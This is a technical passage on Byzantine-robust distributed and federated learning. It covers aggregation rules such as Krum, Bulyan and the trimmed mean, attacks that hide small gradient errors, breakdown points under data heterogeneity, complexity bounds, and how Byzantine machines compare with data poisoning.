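Krum scores a gradient by its total distance from others, which is a weak test when there are many parameters. Suppose a network has a million parameters and the noise in each coordinate of an honest gradient has standard deviation 0.01. The noise then has length 10, and two honest gradients are typically 14.1 apart. A Byzantine machine can send the true gradient with 10 added to a single coordinate. This vector is also about 14.1 from each honest gradient, but the error in that coordinate is a thousand times the standard deviation. In general, the size of the error that can be hidden this way grows like $\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the number of parameters.

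According to Bareilles and colleagues, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault's *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) identified vulnerabilities in distance-based rules and introduced a remedy called Bulyan. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes Bulyan as using Krum repeatedly to select a set of gradients, then averaging those closest to their coordinate-wise median. Bulyan requires $m\ge4q+3$ machines to tolerate $q$ Byzantine ones, so fewer than a quarter of the machines may be Byzantine.

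The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean limit the error in each coordinate, but small errors across many coordinates can add up. If the only assumption is that the variance of honest gradients is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, both rules can have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{pq/m}$, according to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022). The best possible order is $\sigma\sqrt{q/m}$, which the paper's estimators reach. For a model with a million parameters ($p = 10^6$), the two orders differ by a factor of 1,000. The median and trimmed mean are still attractive for small models because they are fast and work well in low dimension, as *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes.

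*A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes an attack that uses small errors. In the example with a million parameters, the Byzantine machines could all send the true gradient with 0.005 subtracted from every coordinate. Their error has length 5, half that of an honest machine's noise, so Krum tends to select one of their gradients. The paper reports that its attack also works against the trimmed mean and Bulyan.

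### Small biases over many steps

An error of this kind matters more if it points the same way at every step. Over 10,000 steps of equal size, a constant bias moves the parameters 10,000 times as far as it does in one step, while independent noise moves them only about 100 times as far.

Averaging over time leaves attackers less noise to hide in. Each honest machine keeps a running average $v_i$, called momentum, and sends this instead of its latest gradient:

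$$v_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)v_i+\beta g_i.$$

With $\beta=0.1$, the noise falls to about 23% of its original size if the true gradient changes slowly. The honest vectors then lie closer together, so a Byzantine vector must be closer to them to escape notice. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) cites *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) among the works that use such methods to counter attacks that exploit gradient noise.

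Momentum cannot remove differences between honest machines' gradients that come from their data. A company that trains in its own data centre can shuffle the examples so that all machines draw from the same distribution. But hospitals or phones that train a shared model on their own records have different data, so their honest gradients continue to differ no matter how many steps momentum averages over.

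### Measuring how much honest machines differ

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the average loss on machine $i$'s data, $H$ the set of honest machines, and $\ell_H$ the average of their losses. Their data satisfy $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity if, for every $\theta$,

$$\frac1{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta)-\nabla\ell_H(\theta)\|_2^2\ \le\ G^2+B^2\|\nabla\ell_H(\theta)\|_2^2.$$

The number $G$ limits how much the honest machines' gradients differ at the minimum of $\ell_H$, where their average is zero. The number $B$ allows larger differences as the average gradient grows.

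Earlier theory mostly set $B=0$, which excludes even simple regression. For example, suppose a model predicts $\theta x$ for an input $x$, with half the squared error as its loss. One machine holds the input 1 with target 0, so its gradient is $\theta$. Another holds the input 0 with target 1, so its gradient is always 0. The average gradient is $\theta/2$ and the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which no constant $G^2$ can bound. But the condition holds with equality when $G=0$ and $B=1$.

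### The breakdown point

Allouah and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee any finite error if the Byzantine share $q/m$ is at least

$$\frac1{2+B^2}.$$

This breakdown point is 1/2 when $B=0$, 1/3 when $B=1$ and 1/6 when $B=2$.

Adding one Byzantine machine to the regression example shows why the limit is 1/3 at $B=1$. The new machine sends $\theta-z$ at every step, for some large number $z$. The server then receives three gradients:

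$$\theta-z,\qquad0,\qquad\theta.$$

If the machine that sends $\theta-z$ is Byzantine, the honest loss has its minimum at 0. If the machine that sends $\theta$ is Byzantine, the minimum is at $z$. Both honest pairs satisfy the condition with $G=0$ and $B=1$, and the server receives the same messages in either case. Whatever value the algorithm outputs, it is at least $z/2$ from one of the two minima. The honest loss there is at least $z^2/16$ above its lowest value, or 62,500 for $z=1000$, and $z$ can be as large as the adversary wants. (The Kearns–Li limit on learning from malicious examples also rests on two situations that produce the same evidence.)

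For more machines, let $q$ of them send $\theta-z$, another $q$ send $\theta$, and the remaining $m-2q$ send 0. Either group of $q$ could be Byzantine. If those that send $\theta-z$ are, a share $u=q/(m-q)$ of the honest machines sends $\theta$ and the rest send 0. Their average is $u\theta$ and their variance is

$$u(1-u)\theta^2=\Big(\frac mq-2\Big)(u\theta)^2.$$

The condition therefore holds with $G=0$ whenever $B^2\ge m/q-2$, or equivalently $q/m\ge1/(2+B^2)$. The same calculation applies to the other honest set, with $\theta-z$ in place of $\theta$. Allouah and colleagues' construction is slightly more general, because it gives the $m-2q$ machines in the middle a weakly curved loss instead of a flat one.

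### The error that remains below the breakdown point

With fewer Byzantine machines, $z$ can no longer be arbitrarily large, but some ambiguity remains. Take $B=0$ and give every machine a loss of curvature $\mu$. For $q$ machines the minimum is at $z$, and for all others it is at 0. If those $q$ machines are honest, the minimum of the honest loss is at $uz$, and if they are Byzantine it is at 0. The condition allows $z^2$ to be as large as $G^2/(u(1-u)\mu^2)$. Any output is at least half of $uz$ from one of the two minima, which gives an unavoidable excess loss of

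$$\frac{\mu(uz)^2}{8}=\frac{G^2}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{q}{m-2q}.$$

For general $B$, Allouah and colleagues replaced $m-2q$ with $m-(2+B^2)q$. With ten machines and $B=1$, the fraction is 0.14 for one Byzantine machine, 0.5 for two and 3 for three. Four Byzantine machines exceed the breakdown point. Neither more training steps nor more examples from the same machines can lower this error.

They also proved that gradient descent with a robust rule comes close to this limit. If the rule had the best possible coefficient, $q/(m-2q)$, the guaranteed error would be four times the lower bound, and the guarantee would hold up to the breakdown point. They knew of no rule with exactly this coefficient. Replacing each gradient with an average of its nearest neighbours before applying a rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean gives a coefficient within a constant factor of the best, so the guarantee holds only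 up to a smaller share of Byzantine machines.

One experiment tested the breakdown point by training a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest machines, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine machines that sent gradients with reversed signs. The server combined nearest-neighbour averaging with each of four rules, and every combination failed once more than a quarter of the machines were Byzantine. A breakdown point of 1/4 corresponds to $B^2=2$. The result agrees with the theory that differences in data lower the tolerable share of Byzantine machines well below 1/2, but it doesn't prove that every other rule would fail at the same point. In a regression experiment with 20 honest machines, the measured error and the upper bound followed similar curves as the number of Byzantine machines grew. When more than a quarter of the machines were Byzantine, the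 bound exceeded the loss before training, so it no longer guaranteed any improvement from training.

### How many steps training needs

Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, separate the final error into a part that never disappears and a part that shrinks with training. They assume $B=0$ and measure the error by the length of the gradient. When the loss is not convex, getting the second part down to $\varepsilon$ takes a number of steps that grows at least like

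$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}\Big(\frac{\rho q}{m}+\frac1{m-q}\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\rho$ describes the aggregation rule. There is also a smaller term of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ that remains without noise.

With 100 machines, ten of them Byzantine, and $\rho=1$, the bracket is $0.1+0.011=0.111$. Nine honest machines with no Byzantine ones would give the same value, so the ten Byzantine machines remove most of the benefit of averaging out noise over 100 machines. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of steps by 16.

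Shi and colleagues also designed methods that match their lower bounds for nonconvex losses up to logarithmic factors. They claim the same for strongly convex losses, but the upper and lower bounds they list for that case also differ by powers of the condition number (the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest), which can be large.

### Are Byzantine machines worse than poisoned data?

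Byzantine machines can do anything that machines with poisoned data can, but their extra freedom doesn't always matter. In the regression example, a machine that holds the input 1 with target $z$ sends $\theta-z$ simply by following the instructions.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result for training on fresh examples at every step in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. With $B=0$, poisoned machines can force an error of order $qG^2/(m\mu)$, and momentum with the trimmed mean guarantees an error of the same order even against Byzantine machines. Defending against Byzantine machines rather than poisoned ones therefore increases this error by at most a constant factor.

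When the training dataset is fixed, a separate issue is how well the model does on new examples. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studied this through stability, the most that replacing one honest training example can change the loss on any input. It analysed convex losses and a rule that averages the set of $m-q$ gradients with the least variance in their most variable direction. Poisoned machines add a term proportional to $q/(m-q)$ to this maximum change. Byzantine machines, when they make up at least a third of the total, add a term of order at least $\sqrt{q/(m-2q)}$.

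The difference arises because Byzantine machines can react to gradients during training, whereas the data on poisoned machines is fixed before training begins. If one honest example changes, Byzantine machines can detect the altered gradient and start pushing the parameters in the opposite direction. With 15 machines, ignoring constants, the Byzantine term is twice the poisoning term when five machines are bad and three times when seven are.

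Boudou and colleagues constructed a data distribution on which this gap carries over to the error on new examples. With fewer than a third of the machines bad, Byzantine machines also did substantially more harm in a simulation with 15 machines and a single parameter. Whether the gap in that range is more than a constant factor remains open.

Bareilles and colleagues cite work suggesting that gradient attacks and data poisoning are equivalent. Boudou and colleagues object that one such claim, by Farhadkhani and colleagues in 2022, covers only plain averaging, which has no guarantee against either attack. Together, the results suggest that the two attacks do similar damage to the training loss, but that Byzantine machines can harm performance on new examples more than poisoned data can, at least in the worst case and for the rule Boudou and colleagues analysed.

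Boudou and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could narrow this gap. A machine would use these cryptographic proofs to show that it computed its gradient from data it committed to earlier, without revealing the data. A Byzantine machine could then do no more harm than one whose data had been poisoned.

Robust rules can do worse than plain averaging against weaker attacks. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers machines with correct inputs but wrong labels, which shift the gradient by a limited amount. Suppose four honest machines send 0, 0, 0 and 10, and a poisoned one sends 5. The honest average is 2.5. The average of all five is 3, but the median is 0 because it treats the honest machine with unusual data as an outlier. Peng and colleagues proved that plain averaging has a lower error bound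 than leading robust rules when the machines' data differ enough, and they found supporting evidence in experiments.

### Large models

The experiments of Allouah and colleagues provide little evidence about large networks, since a standard linear classifier for MNIST has only 7,850 parameters. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) analyses a method in which machines send only the sign of each coordinate and the server takes a majority vote. The paper describes very high dimension as a limitation of the field, because the guarantees weaken as the number of parameters and the differences in data grow. It leaves open how much robustness its own method would lose on extremely large models.

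Krum and the median are also hard to use at large scale because they need each machine's gradient separately. Large training runs usually add up gradients in stages, so no computer has to store them all. For 1,000 machines and a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the separate gradients total 20 terabytes at every step.
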